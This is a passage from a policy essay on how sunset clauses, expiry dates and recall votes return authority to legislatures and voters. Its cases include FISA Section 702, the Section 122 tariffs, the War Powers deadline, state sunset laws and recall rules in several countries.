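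Kysar answers that budget baselines shift and that the rules requiring Congress to offset new costs have exceptions. For example, if budget officials assume an expiring program will continue, renewing it can appear to cost nothing. An expiry date can also make a program look cheaper. The same program would appear to cost $30 billion if it expired after three years, even if everyone expected Congress to renew it.

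Another drawback is that each renewal gives the people who benefit from a law a reason to lobby again, and gives legislators a chance to seek something in return. Gersen accepts that temporary laws affect this trade. The danger is probably greatest for a tax break or subsidy with a few large beneficiaries, who will watch the expiry date more closely than anyone else.

Expiry dates do seem to produce some learning. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. Americans' messages to them end up in the same database, which the FBI can search without a warrant. A surveillance court opinion of April 2022 recorded more than 278,000 improper searches, according to Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter. Members of Congress used the 2026 deadline to press for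 a warrant rule. The House passed a bill with weaker safeguards, including approval by government lawyers before searches and prison terms for deliberate misuse.

That supports Gersen's claim that an expiry date can make legislators return to a subject. But they could already have acted on the 2022 figures, and a dispute over who should run the intelligence agencies had more influence than any new evidence on whether Congress renewed the power in time.

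### What expires

An expiry date can end the power, the body that holds it, or the measures made under it. Ending only the power stops new decisions but leaves old ones in force. The President's authority to reorganise agencies lapsed in 1984, for example, but the agencies did not return to their earlier form. Ending a body also requires deciding who takes over its work, staff and records. The Federal Energy Administration was due to expire in June 1976. Congress kept it going, then moved its functions into the new Department of Energy in 1977.

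Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 sets an expiry date for measures taken under it. A president may impose duties of up to 15 percent to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems, but each set of duties ends after 150 days unless Congress passes a law to extend it. Presidents left the section largely unused for more than 50 years. Trump invoked it on 20 February 2026, hours after the Supreme Court ruled against his emergency tariffs, to impose a 10 percent surcharge on most imports (Anadolu Agency, *Why Trump's temporary global tariffs are expiring and what comes next*, 2026).

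Congress did not extend the surcharge, so it ended on 24 July under the 150-day limit, as the limit's drafters intended. KIRO 7's *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* had reported that lawmakers were unlikely to act before the November elections because voters were unhappy about the cost of living.

The administration put new tariffs in place the same day. Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026) describes additional duties, mostly of 10 or 12.5 percent, on 60 economies that supply more than 99 percent of US imports. The stated reason was that these economies had failed to keep out goods made with forced labor. Section 301 of the same Act has no cap on rates, and its tariffs last four years and can be renewed.

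The President still lost some freedom in the change. Section 301 requires officials to collect comments, hold hearings and make findings about each country, so he can't raise a rate overnight as he did with the emergency tariffs. But he exchanged a capped tariff lasting 150 days for an uncapped one lasting four years. A drafter who wants an expiry date to end a policy has to check which other grants of authority would allow the same policy, and could require a new vote before the delegate uses one of them as a replacement.

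The case also supports Adler and Walker's argument. The 150-day limit applied to the tariffs, not to the power to impose them, which remains in the statute for the next president. If section 122 had needed renewal every ten years, Congress would have had to decide at least once since 1974 whether it still wanted presidents to have that power.

### The length of the term and the review

Emergency powers usually have short terms because the principal hands them over quickly and knows little about how the delegate will use them. A term of 60 or 150 days limits the damage a delegate can do, but leaves little time to gather evidence. Five years is long enough for a proper review, but also gives the delegate more time to do damage.

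The date also determines which legislators will vote on renewal. Section 702 expired in June 2026, and Democrats won both chambers in November. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to renew it before the new Congress met because his party would write a very different version. Gersen describes this shift of control between present and future majorities as one of the main effects of temporary laws. A drafter who wants a considered decision would choose a date some months after a new legislature starts work, rather than in the weeks around an election.

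Legislators also need evidence before the expiry date. The delegate knows most about how it has used the power, but it wants renewal, so drafters should also require a report from someone else. The improper FBI searches came to light through a court opinion published a year after it was issued. A review due a month before expiry would come too late to change a bill. The nine months allowed by the AI Act is more realistic, although the Commission reports on its own powers.

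### Matters pending at expiry

When a power ends, the delegate usually has work under way, and stopping that work at once can harm people who relied on it. Drafters therefore add a savings clause, which lets some of the old authority continue. If the clause preserves too much of that authority, the expiry date has little effect.

Congress passed the independent counsel law in 1978, after Watergate, so that prosecutors outside the Justice Department's normal control could investigate senior officials. By 1999 both parties had seen independent counsels investigate their own members, most recently in Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton, and Congress let the law expire on 30 June. The Justice Department replaced it with regulations under which the Attorney General appoints a special counsel.

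Pending cases continued, however, and each counsel could judge whether his own case needed to continue, so he kept control over when his authority ended. David Barrett, appointed in 1995 to investigate the housing secretary Henry Cisneros, finished in 2006 after spending more than $20 million.

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the 2001 attacks, let the FBI obtain business records through the surveillance court. Congress renewed it several times before 2020. Gersen notes that when the first deadline came, at the end of 2005, Congress passed a three-month extension and then renewed most of the expiring provisions in March 2006. In March 2020 the House passed a longer renewal. Days later the Senate passed a short extension instead, but the House did not take it up. In May the Senate passed the longer renewal with amendments. Trump threatened a veto, and the chambers never agreed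 on a final text.

The expanded power therefore lapsed, and an older, narrower one replaced it. But investigators could still use the expanded power in investigations that began before the lapse, or for offences that occurred before it. An investigation of a long-established terrorist group may stay open for many years, so the exception could cover much of the original work.

Section 702 of FISA lapsed on 12 June, but its savings clause lets collection continue. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, explains that the surveillance court approves annual certifications setting the scope of collection, and that collection may continue until they expire. The court approved the latest certifications in March 2026, and agencies may go on collecting until 17 March 2027, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section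 702?*, from the newsletter Banner and Backbone. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a hearing that collection had not fallen substantially.

A better design would forbid new work from the expiry date onward but let existing work continue for a fixed period. It would also have someone other than the delegate decide which matters are still pending.

### One vote or a bundle

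A vote on renewal alone shows what legislators think of the power, but supporters often attach renewal to other legislation or ask for a short extension.

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Republican leaders in the House could not pass a five-year or an 18-month renewal because some of their own members wanted a warrant rule. Congress first extended the deadline by ten days (Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026)). On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a bill that renewed the power until 2029 but also banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. Senate leaders had no interest in the ban. They sent back a 45-day extension, which the House passed by 261 to 111 hours before the new deadline (KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026)).

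The next attempt at a short extension, for three weeks, failed in the House by 218 votes to 198, with 19 Republicans voting no. Democrats had refused to support an extension unless President Trump withdrew his choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting Director of National Intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, described the coming lapse as the first in the provision's history.

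Short extensions are attractive because legislators have to agree on very little. They also keep the old terms in force, which suits a delegate who dislikes the proposed reforms. Legislators can repeat them until opponents tire, and a drafter can't prevent this because a later legislature can change any expiry date. But an extension still needs approval from both chambers and the President, so an unrelated dispute can block it.

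By November, Clayton held the post and the dispute over Pulte had ended, but the power was still lapsed. Restoring it required a new law, so its opponents now only had to wait.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports renewal, said it could pass that year only as part of a larger bill. The obvious candidate was the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. More than two dozen advocacy groups asked congressional leaders to keep renewal out of any such bill (Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*). They objected that members would have to accept warrantless searches or vote against the defence bill, with no separate vote on a warrant rule. Hamilton's argument depends on legislators taking a clear position on the power, which bundling prevents.

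A drafter can't bind later Congresses here either, but can give renewal bills a fast track to a separate vote. A chamber's majority can switch off that procedure, as happened with the tariff resolutions, but it has to do so openly.

### Cancelling the date

The British government proposed a far broader expiry in 2022. After leaving the EU, the UK had kept thousands of EU rules as domestic law. The government's bill would have made most of them expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers decided to keep or replace them.

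Officials then had to find out which laws would expire. Their first public list had about 2,400, and the count kept rising as departments searched. Businesses, unions and environmental groups warned that useful protections might disappear by accident. In May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, dropped the general expiry. The Act Parliament passed in June instead listed about 600 laws to revoke and left the rest in force.

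The plan would also have given ministers more control than Parliament over which rules survived, because a rule would lapse unless ministers decided to keep it. An expiry date returns authority to a legislature only if the legislature controls renewal. The one-year limit in the National Emergencies Act has the same weakness, because the president can renew an emergency without Congress's approval.

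Making expiry the default instead of survival requires a full list of what the expiry date will affect and an idea of who relies on each item. San Francisco learned too late how little it could do without its engineer, while the British government found a similar dependence before the expiry date and had time to change its bill.

### The War Powers clock

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must notify Congress within 48 hours. The president must end their use within 60 days unless Congress declares war or authorises the operation, but may take up to 30 more days to withdraw them safely. CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices* quotes David Janovsky of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, as saying the 30 days were not a "blank check" to continue fighting.

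On paper this is a strong expiry rule, since opponents of a war need no votes to end it. But it depends on the meaning of "hostilities", which presidents have interpreted for themselves. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air operations in Libya did not amount to hostilities, and continued them past the 60 days.

The latest test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Trump notified Congress on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. Republicans had blocked more than half a dozen resolutions to limit the war, though several of them said they expected a vote on authorisation after the deadline. On 30 April the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators that a ceasefire in early April had paused or stopped the 60-day clock. The next day Trump wrote to congressional leaders that hostilities had "terminated".

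American forces were still blockading Iranian ports, and more than 50,000 service members remained in the region, according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, did not think the statute supported Hegseth's reading. Congress did not try to settle the matter that day because both chambers were starting a week's recess (Reason, *Trump Had 60 Days To End the Iran War*, 2026).

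Hegseth's "pauses or stops" covers two very different rules. The last exchange of fire, on 7 April, came 36 days after Trump's notice. If the ceasefire paused the clock, Trump had 24 days left when fighting resumed. If it reset the clock, he would get another 60. *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (Everett, 2026) reported that the administration planned to reset it. A president could then fight for 59 days, stop briefly and begin again without ever reaching the limit.

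In June the Senate voted 50 to 48, with four Republicans in favor, for a concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw from hostilities. The Week's *Trump vs Congress* (2026) pointed out that it lacked the force of law. The 1973 resolution had relied on concurrent resolutions to bind a president, but *Chadha* ended that. In July Trump notified Congress that military action had restarted (CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers* (2026)). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that Congress was still divided over how to respond to possible further action.

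The deadline had some political effect, since Trump wrote his letter on the day of the deadline, and Everett thought the letter seemed designed to sideline senators who wanted a vote. But the ceasefire came more than three weeks earlier, so the deadline did not end the fighting, nor did it prevent the fighting from resuming. A tighter clause would define hostilities to include a blockade and would count all days of fighting against the same adversary within, say, a year. Someone would still have to enforce it, and courts have repeatedly dismissed suits by members of Congress who tried to do so.

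### Why some dates held and others did not

| Authority | Who would bear the cost of a lapse | Short extension | Who could enforce the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent counsel (1999) | Future investigations of officials | Little support | Judges, who could no longer appoint counsel |
| Section 215 (2020) | Investigators, mainly in new cases | Passed the Senate only | The surveillance court |
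| Section 122 tariffs (2026) | An administration with other tariff powers | Needed an Act that few expected | Importers, by suing |
| Section 702 (2026) | Intelligence agencies, mostly after March 2027 | Two passed, a third failed | The surveillance court and communications companies |
| Retained EU law (2023) | Businesses, workers and others relying on the rules | Unnecessary, as ministers changed the bill | Courts |
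| War Powers clock (2026) | The President | Unnecessary, as he declared hostilities over | Nobody in practice |

The consequences of a lapse explain much of the difference. Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal votes and concludes that they depend on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that returns when the temporary one ends. In the earlier tariff example, the median legislator had no reason to renew the President's power, because policy would return to 5. If it would return to 1 instead, both the legislator and the President would prefer a new law and would probably agree on one. It makes no difference whether the temporary policy was at 8 or 6.

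The drafter of a sunset clause influences the renewal vote by choosing the fallback, which is what happens if the power expires. Legislators are likely to renew a power with a harsh fallback even when the delegate has performed badly, because they can't accept the alternative, but they can more easily refuse when the fallback is mild. Section 702's savings clause made the fallback mild for nine months, which helps explain why the House rejected a third short extension after passing two. Pressure to renew should increase as March 2027 approaches, and the officials who run the program asked Congress to act by 9 December 2026.

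Expiry dates are also easier to enforce when the delegate needs someone else's cooperation. Importers have to pay tariffs and can sue for refunds. Section 702 depends on help from communications companies, some of which had indicated before the lapse that they might stop participating if they lost legal protection. Clayton cited this risk as a reason to renew Section 702 soon, although existing orders still oblige companies to comply. A president with forces already in the field, however, can continue the operation for some time without anyone else's agreement.

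The president still eventually needs money. The administration had asked for $67 billion in extra funding for the Iran conflict, and Congress adjourned before the November elections without a clear way to pass it. A president can veto a bill that cuts off funds but not Congress's refusal to provide new ones. A drafter who expects the delegate to dispute an expiry date can therefore end the funding on that date too, and remove legal protection from anyone who continues to help afterwards.

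## What expiry dates have removed

The record of general sunset laws in the US states is better evidence of how often an expiry date ends anything than disputes over single powers such as section 702, because each law covers many agencies. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and 36 states eventually had one. Common Cause, a citizens' group, promoted the idea. Stephens (1982) explains in *The Status of Sunset in the States*, the group's survey of the results, that Common Cause meant the threat of closure mainly to make legislators examine agencies they would otherwise ignore.

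### How a Texas review works

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* describes the review process. The agency under review first evaluates itself. Staff of the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission then study its performance and costs, and whether the state still needs it. The commission holds public hearings and recommends that the legislature keep, change or abolish the agency. If the legislature does nothing, the agency closes.

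According to McNeely's *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?*, Texas reviews each agency every 12 years, and an agency that loses its authority has a year to wind up its work. A bill to continue an agency also needs the governor's acquiescence. When McNeely wrote in the 1990s, the commission had eight legislators and two members of the public. The leaders of the two chambers appointed all ten, so the legislature had its own source of information.

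The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programs outright and another 54 by merging them or moving their work elsewhere. The commission does not publish a total for agencies that survived with changes, though it says 80 percent of its recommendations since 2001 have become law.

The Texas Lottery Commission closed under this process in 2025. The review found that the commission had often been passive in critical functions, and the legislature declined to pass the bill to continue it. But a separate law moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department, so the state kept the commission's powers.

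The sunset commission also credits its reviews with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for each dollar it received. Much of this depends on its own forecasts. It expects the 2025 changes to save a net $135 million over five years, but that includes a staff estimate that the prison department will save $147 million by placing inmates in rehabilitation programs sooner. Without those savings, the changes would have a net cost.

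### How many bodies have closed

Stephens counted nearly 1,500 sunset reviews in 35 states up to the end of 1981. Legislatures ended almost one in five of the bodies reviewed, changed about a third, and re-created fewer than half with little or no change.

Closures then slowed sharply. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, reports that states closed 271 boards and agencies in the six or so years to 1982 and only 54 more by January 1989, for a total of 325. McNeely, using figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures, reports that about 13 percent of the agencies reviewed between 1976 and 1989 closed. If the two sources cover the same reviews, states had carried out about 2,500 by 1989, and only about one in 20 of the last 1,000 led to a closure. This estimate is rough because it combines separate surveys.

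More recent figures depend heavily on which states are in the sample. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) reports results from 11 states, where 21 percent of reviews ended a board or law. Ohio supplied more than half the reviews and most of the closures, because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to 11 percent. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware closed nothing in 48 reviews.

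| Reviews | Number | Bodies or laws ended | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 states, 1976–1981 | Nearly 1,500 | 271 | Almost one in five | Stephens; Daniels |
| All sunset states, 1976–1989 | About 2,500 (estimate) | 325 | 13% | Daniels; McNeely |
| 11 states, 2005–2014 | 505 | 104 | 21% | Baugus and Bose |
| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 25 | 11% | Baugus and Bose |
| Texas since 1977 | 603 | 42, plus 54 merged or moved | 7%, or 16% with mergers | Texas Sunset Advisory Commission |

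### What kinds of bodies closed

Most of the agencies that expiry dates have removed were small licensing and regulatory boards, and some had already stopped working. Mississippi scheduled 16 agencies for review in 1980 and found that only one was functioning. States usually began with such boards because they were easy to study, but many covered their costs from licence fees, so closing them saved the state little.

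Some closures also changed less than one might expect from the count. A 2002 review in Maryland recommended that the state keep regulating electrolysis, a method of hair removal, although the profession had too few members to support its own board. The state replaced the board with a new committee under its nursing board. Florida closed 90 agencies after 1978 but created 104 new ones.

Legislatures treated some agencies as too important to close. Stephens gives the example of a public utility commission, where reviewers could ask only how well it worked. No one believed the threat of closure because it was too harsh a fallback.

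### Why states gave up their sunset laws

By 1990, 12 of the 36 states with sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. Daniels cites a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney, who found that all of these states except Illinois had legislatures poorly equipped to review agencies. Part-time legislators with few staff struggled to do it. In 1977 Alabama's House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, and it did the same the next year.

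Other states decided the results did not justify the cost. South Carolina's auditors carried out 117 reviews over 20 years and recommended 15 closures, but only two minor agencies closed. The legislature ended the program in 1998, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

Lobbying was another problem. A third of the officials Stephens surveyed said they heard only from licensed professionals during reviews. In 1981 North Carolina's sunset commission angered the state's lawyers and doctors with its recommendations about the boards that oversee them. They objected, and the legislature responded by removing the commission's staff and repealing automatic termination.

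Texas nearly dropped its sunset law in 1993. Governor Ann Richards called the process "the lobbyists' full-employment act", because a bill that must pass to keep an agency alive attracts other proposals. For example, a fight over telephone deregulation became part of the review of the Public Utility Commission. The law survived, and some states that had dropped theirs, including Delaware, Illinois and Nevada, went back to regular reviews.

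### Do sunset laws reduce regulation?

The threat of expiry might lead agencies to regulate less, even if few of them close. The two main statistical studies that find large benefits are by researchers with links to groups that favour lighter regulation, though academic journals published both.

Sobel and Dove (2016), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, compared all 50 states and concluded that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce regulation. They studied expiry dates on agency rules, not on agencies, so their results provide little evidence about agency reviews like those in Texas.

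*State Regulatory Review* (2012), a working paper by Sobel and Dove for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, compares six measures of regulation, including a Forbes ranking, enforcement spending and the number of new rules, with 15 features of each state's procedures. States with expiry dates on rules had less regulation on all six measures. They ranked about nine places better on the Forbes list and spent about $7 less per resident on enforcement. The estimated reduction in new rules per resident was about a quarter of the level in a state with none of the 15 features.

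These results are less secure than the conclusion suggests. When Sobel and Dove used totals instead of figures per resident, and adjusted for population, the effect was statistically significant on only three of the six measures. They described the results on two others as just short of significance, but chance could easily have produced them. The counts of new rules covered only 28 states, and the later models used those 28 cases to estimate the separate effects of 20 variables.

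The study also compares different states rather than the same state before and after it adopted expiry dates. Sobel and Dove point out that if heavily regulated states had been more likely to adopt expiry dates, the bias would have hidden their effect. But states that already disliked regulation may have been more likely to adopt them, which would exaggerate the effect.

Tennessee is a puzzling case for the conclusion that expiry dates reduce regulation. Its new rules expire after a year unless the legislature extends them, but between 2005 and 2010 the legislature let only one expire. If the law reduced regulation there, it probably did so by discouraging agencies from writing certain rules.

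### Do they make states richer?

Quandt and Jones (2026) tested the effect of sunset laws on economic output per person in *An Iridescent Sunset*. According to the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*, they used data from 1963 to 2022 and distinguished between expiry dates for agencies, expiry dates for rules, and reviews led by the executive. Quandt is chief economist at the institute, which campaigns for conservative state policies.

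Their first method compared the change in output in states that adopted sunset laws with the change over the same years in states that had not. This works only if output in the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. One estimate was a gain of 59.8 percent, or $14,000 per person. A brief Quandt wrote for the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, gives a lower figure from the same research, 27 percent or about $9,000 within ten years. It also reports that the effect shrinks when poorly matched states are left out, and that some groups of adopters had smaller or even negative results.

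Even 27 percent is hard to believe. It would mean that states raised their output by more than a quarter in a decade by reviewing agencies, many of them small licensing boards. Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1979, just before or during a surge in oil prices that would have raised their output anyway. Oil might also help explain why the gains tapered off after about five years.

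Their second method compared each state with a weighted mix of other states with a similar history. Only Tennessee had a robust result, a gain of about $3,000 per person after it adopted expiry dates for rules. The Cicero Institute dates that adoption to 1991, while Sobel and Dove date Tennessee's one-year rule to 1982. The difference matters because the method depends on knowing when the policy began.

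Quandt's explanation for the pattern is more convincing than the size of the estimates. He thinks early reviews clear a backlog of agencies with little value, and the survivors then learn how to get through the process. The sharp fall in closures after 1982 fits this account.

Independent evidence is thinner and points to more modest effects. Waller's 2009 doctoral dissertation at Clemson University, *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, found that states with sunset programs spent less while providing more services. He attributed this to closer oversight, not to closing agencies. But Baugus and Bose quote a simpler comparison by Waller in which the difference in spending was not statistically significant, so his finding depends on how he adjusted for other differences between states. Quandt and Jones acknowledge that earlier studies had not found that sunset laws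 improved efficiency or reduced waste.

### Expired federal authorisations

Congress often ignores expiry dates on its own spending programs. It usually creates a program in one law and recommends a level of funding, called an authorisation of appropriations, in that law or a later one. The recommendation may have an end date. Separate laws, mostly annual, provide the money.

*Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the budget for Congress, identified 1,447 authorisations that had expired before fiscal 2026. Congress still provided $494 billion that year for activities linked to 512 of them. The office could not link the rest to any funding but warned that some funding might exist. The 2025 edition gave a similar total of $500 billion for 457 expired authorisations.

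House and Senate rules can block funding for a program without a current authorisation, but both chambers have often waived or suspended those rules. The National Taxpayers Union complains in *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure* that Congress largely ignores the budget office's annual warnings. The group favours lower spending, but the figures support this complaint.

Congress still votes each year on most of the money for these programs. The law that created a program usually remains in force when its recommended funding level expires, so the agency keeps its legal authority. The expiry dates were meant to make Congress regularly rewrite the programs' rules, and it has given that up. Missing a date has no consequences, so there is little pressure to meet it.

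### What closures and rule counts miss

The number of agencies closed is a poor measure of legislative control. A legislature that studies an agency, approves of its work and renews it has kept control without closing anything, while abolishing a board with no members recovers no authority that anyone was using. The amount of regulation is no better a measure, because a legislature in full control may want strict rules, and an industry with enough influence may get weak ones.

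A count of the changes that legislatures made over the objections of agencies or their supporters would be more useful. For example, in 1979 the Miami Herald reported that Florida's medical board was failing to discipline irresponsible doctors. A sunset review confirmed the problem, and legislators tightened the board's procedures. A third of the states in the 1982 survey had also seen agencies improve their practices before a review began, and a count of closures would miss those improvements.

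Agencies with powerful supporters seem to do better at resisting change. *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* (1997) concluded that an agency with more influence and constituency support would easily resist it. In 1979, Common Cause found a similar pattern when it compared campaign contributions from professions under review in Texas with the share of the commission's recommendations that legislators adopted. Legislators adopted the smallest shares for the two largest contributors, the State Bar and the Texas Real Estate Association. Two cases cannot prove that the contributions caused this, but they suggest that legislators found it hardest to change the bodies with the most money to resist.

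## Removing elected officials by recall vote

An elected official's authority expires at the end of the term unless voters renew it at the next election. A recall vote lets voters end it sooner.

Under the Articles of Confederation, which governed the states before 1789, each state could recall its delegates to Congress at any time and send others. The drafters of the US Constitution left that power out, and voters still cannot recall a member of Congress. Progressive Era reformers revived recall in the early twentieth century as a power for voters. Los Angeles adopted it in 1903, Oregon in 1908 and California in 1911.

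North Dakota was the first US state to recall a governor. *Approaches to recall of elected representatives*, a briefing for the Scottish Parliament by McCall, McKay and Aitken, describes how voters removed Governor Lynn Frazier and two other members of the Non-Partisan League in 1921. The League had supported the recall law only a year earlier. Nineteen states now allow the recall of state officials, and 39 allow the recall of local officials.

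### Grounds and timing

In Britain, a recall petition against a member of Parliament (MP) opens only if a court jails the MP or convicts the MP of making false expenses claims, or if the House of Commons suspends the MP for at least 10 sitting days. Voters cannot start a petition themselves. If 10 percent of the constituency's registered voters sign within six weeks, the MP loses the seat. There is no separate vote on removal, but the MP may stand in the by-election that follows.

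Six petitions to recall MPs opened between 2018 and mid-2024. The first was against Ian Paisley, who had not declared that Sri Lanka's government had paid for his visits there. It failed because only 9.4 percent of voters signed. Four others succeeded, including one signed by 14.7 percent of voters against Margaret Ferrier, whom the Commons had suspended for breaking Covid rules. Scott Benton resigned while the petition against him was still open. Of the four MPs who lost their seats, only Chris Davies fought the by-election, and he lost.

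Most other recall laws let petitioners act for any reason. In British Columbia, an organiser only has to explain the complaint in 200 words or fewer. Peruvian petitioners must state a reason but need no proof, and no petition there has failed because the reason was invalid, according to *Accountability, Political Capture and Selection into Politics* (León Ciliotta, Kleine-Rueschkamp and Artiles, 2018).

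Alistair Clark, a political scientist at Newcastle University, told a Welsh committee that the British grounds for recall help to keep out complaints that are "just political issues". The grounds also let MPs decide whether a colleague's suspension is long enough to trigger a recall petition. A majority that wanted to protect a colleague could vote for a nine-day suspension, which is too short.

A recall law limited to misconduct, like Britain's, does not help voters who object to a policy. In 2011 Governor Scott Walker of Wisconsin took most bargaining powers away from public-sector unions. His opponents said he had no mandate for this because he had not campaigned on it. They collected close to a million signatures in 60 days and forced a recall election in 2012, which Walker won. Under the British rules, they would have had to wait for the next ordinary election.

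Laws that allow recall for any reason usually protect officials for part of their term. British Columbia bars petitions for 18 months after an election and in the six months before the next one. Taiwan protects the first year, Peru allows recall votes only in the second and third years of a four-year term, and Venezuela makes petitioners wait until halfway through. The delay gives an official time to show results, but it also protects one who does serious damage early. It does not guarantee that petitioners will wait to judge the results, and in Peru they filed more than half of their petitions as soon as the law allowed.

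### Signatures and the time to collect them

A signature threshold is a poor guide to the difficulty of a recall petition unless the collection period is also known. Dividing the number of signatures required by the number of days allowed gives the average daily pace a campaign would need.

| Place | Signatures needed | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 40,000 (40% of eligible voters) | 60 days | 667 |
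| Alberta | 36,000 (60% of votes cast) | 90 days | 400 |
| United Kingdom | 10,000 (10% of registered voters) | 6 weeks | 238 |
| Taiwan | 10,000 (10% of eligible voters) | 60 days | 167 |
| California, state legislators | 12,000 (20% of votes cast) | 160 days | 75 |
| North Dakota | 15,000 (25% of votes cast) | 1 year | 41 |

Campaigns need to collect more than the required number of signatures because officials reject some. The pace of signing required in Britain is easier to reach than it looks, because an official writes to every eligible voter and arranges places to sign. In British Columbia, the organisers and their canvassers have to find the signers. Taiwan adds an earlier stage, in which 1 percent of voters must propose the recall.

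By 2024 British Columbians had tried to recall members of their legislature 30 times, and only one petition had collected enough signatures. It was against Paul Reitsma in 1998, and he resigned while officials were still verifying it.

Albertans filed 26 recall petitions in the last months of 2025, nearly all against members of the governing United Conservative Party. The first, against the education minister, collected about 6,500 of the 16,000 signatures it needed (Castanet, *First citizen recall petition against Alberta legislature member fails*). A petition against Premier Danielle Smith collected 2,317 of 12,070 (Rebel News, *Another wave of recall campaigns against UCP MLAs collapse*). By June 2026 none remained active (Farrell, 2026, *Recall petitions against Alberta NDP MLA, former UCP cabinet minister dismissed*), and none had forced a vote.

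Alberta's threshold would be hard to reach even against an unpopular member. Adriana LaGrange won her seat in 2023 with 57.5 percent of the vote, so a petition against her needed more signatures than the number of votes she had received. Signing a petition is also less private than voting, because signers must give their names. A campaign could therefore fail in a district where most voters would have removed the member.

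Another weakness is that an official's ally may be able to block a recall by filing a petition and not pursuing it. Western Standard's *Another recall petition falls short, and two more go unsubmitted* reports a claim that a resident filed a petition against one Alberta member just to stop others from filing. Nobody has proved this, but the petitioner never submitted any signatures. A law could avoid the problem by allowing several petitions at once.

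### Turnout rules

A recall vote usually draws fewer people than a general election, so many laws set a minimum turnout. Peru requires half of registered voters to take part. In a district of 100,000 registered voters, a recall of the mayor would fail with 40,000 votes in favor and 8,000 against, because turnout would be 48 percent. If another 2,000 people voted to keep the mayor, turnout would reach half and the mayor would be removed. Supporters of an official may therefore do better by staying at home. This matters less in Peru than it would elsewhere, since about 85 percent of registered voters take part in municipal elections.

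Taiwan used to have a turnout rule as well. Campaigners blamed the failure of several attempts to recall legislators on this rule and on another that gave them 30 days to collect signatures from 13 percent of voters. In 2016 the legislature lowered the signature requirement to 10 percent and replaced the turnout rule (Taipei Times, 2016). A recall now succeeds if votes in favor outnumber votes against and amount to at least a quarter of all eligible voters, so votes to keep an official can no longer help remove him by raising turnout.

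The change allowed voters to remove Han Kuo-yu, the mayor of Kaohsiung, in June 2020. The vote was 939,090 to 25,051, and removal required 574,996 votes in favor. Only 42 percent of the electorate took part, so he would have stayed in office under the old rule.

A president can also use a recall to his own advantage. Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico promoted the petition for his own 2022 recall vote. More than 90 percent of those who voted wanted him to stay, but turnout was 19 percent. Mexican law requires 40 percent turnout, so the vote could not have removed him whatever the result.

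### Choosing the successor

For over a century, California asked voters on a single ballot whether to remove an official and who should take over if the recall succeeded. The official needed the support of half the voters to stay, but a successor needed only more votes than any other candidate, so an official with 49 percent support could lose the office to someone with 20 percent.

California voters removed Governor Gray Davis in 2003 and chose Arnold Schwarzenegger from 135 candidates to replace him. In *Democrats want to change the rules for California recall elections* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026), Kim Nalder, a political scientist at Sacramento State, doubts that Davis would have lost without the attraction of the alternatives, since there "wasn't that much upset at Davis himself". If she is right, the choice of possible replacements affected the vote on whether to remove him.

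The 2021 attempt to recall Governor Gavin Newsom failed by 61.9 percent to 38.1 percent. The L.A. Times commentary *California's recall system is a mess. Voters can do something about it* (2026) notes that the 2018 election result was exactly the same. Petitioners had needed just under 1.5 million signatures, 12 percent of the votes cast for governor. The recall cost the public more than $200 million and took place less than a year before Newsom was due to face voters anyway.

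In November 2026, Californians approved Proposition 5, which separates the vote on removing an official from the choice of a successor. Wolffe reports in *California voters overhaul recall elections, pass Democratic-backed Prop 5* that about 52 percent were in favor with 91 percent of the vote counted. If voters recall a governor, the lieutenant governor now serves out the term, unless the recall comes early enough for a special election. Special elections generally fill the seats of recalled legislators, and the removed official may run in them.

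Republican opponents argued that voters should choose the successor as well as remove the official, and that additional elections would cost more. Supporters said the old system let parties install candidates who could not win an ordinary election. The old system gave voters more say at the moment of removal, but because they answered both questions at once, they had to judge the official before they knew who the successor would be.

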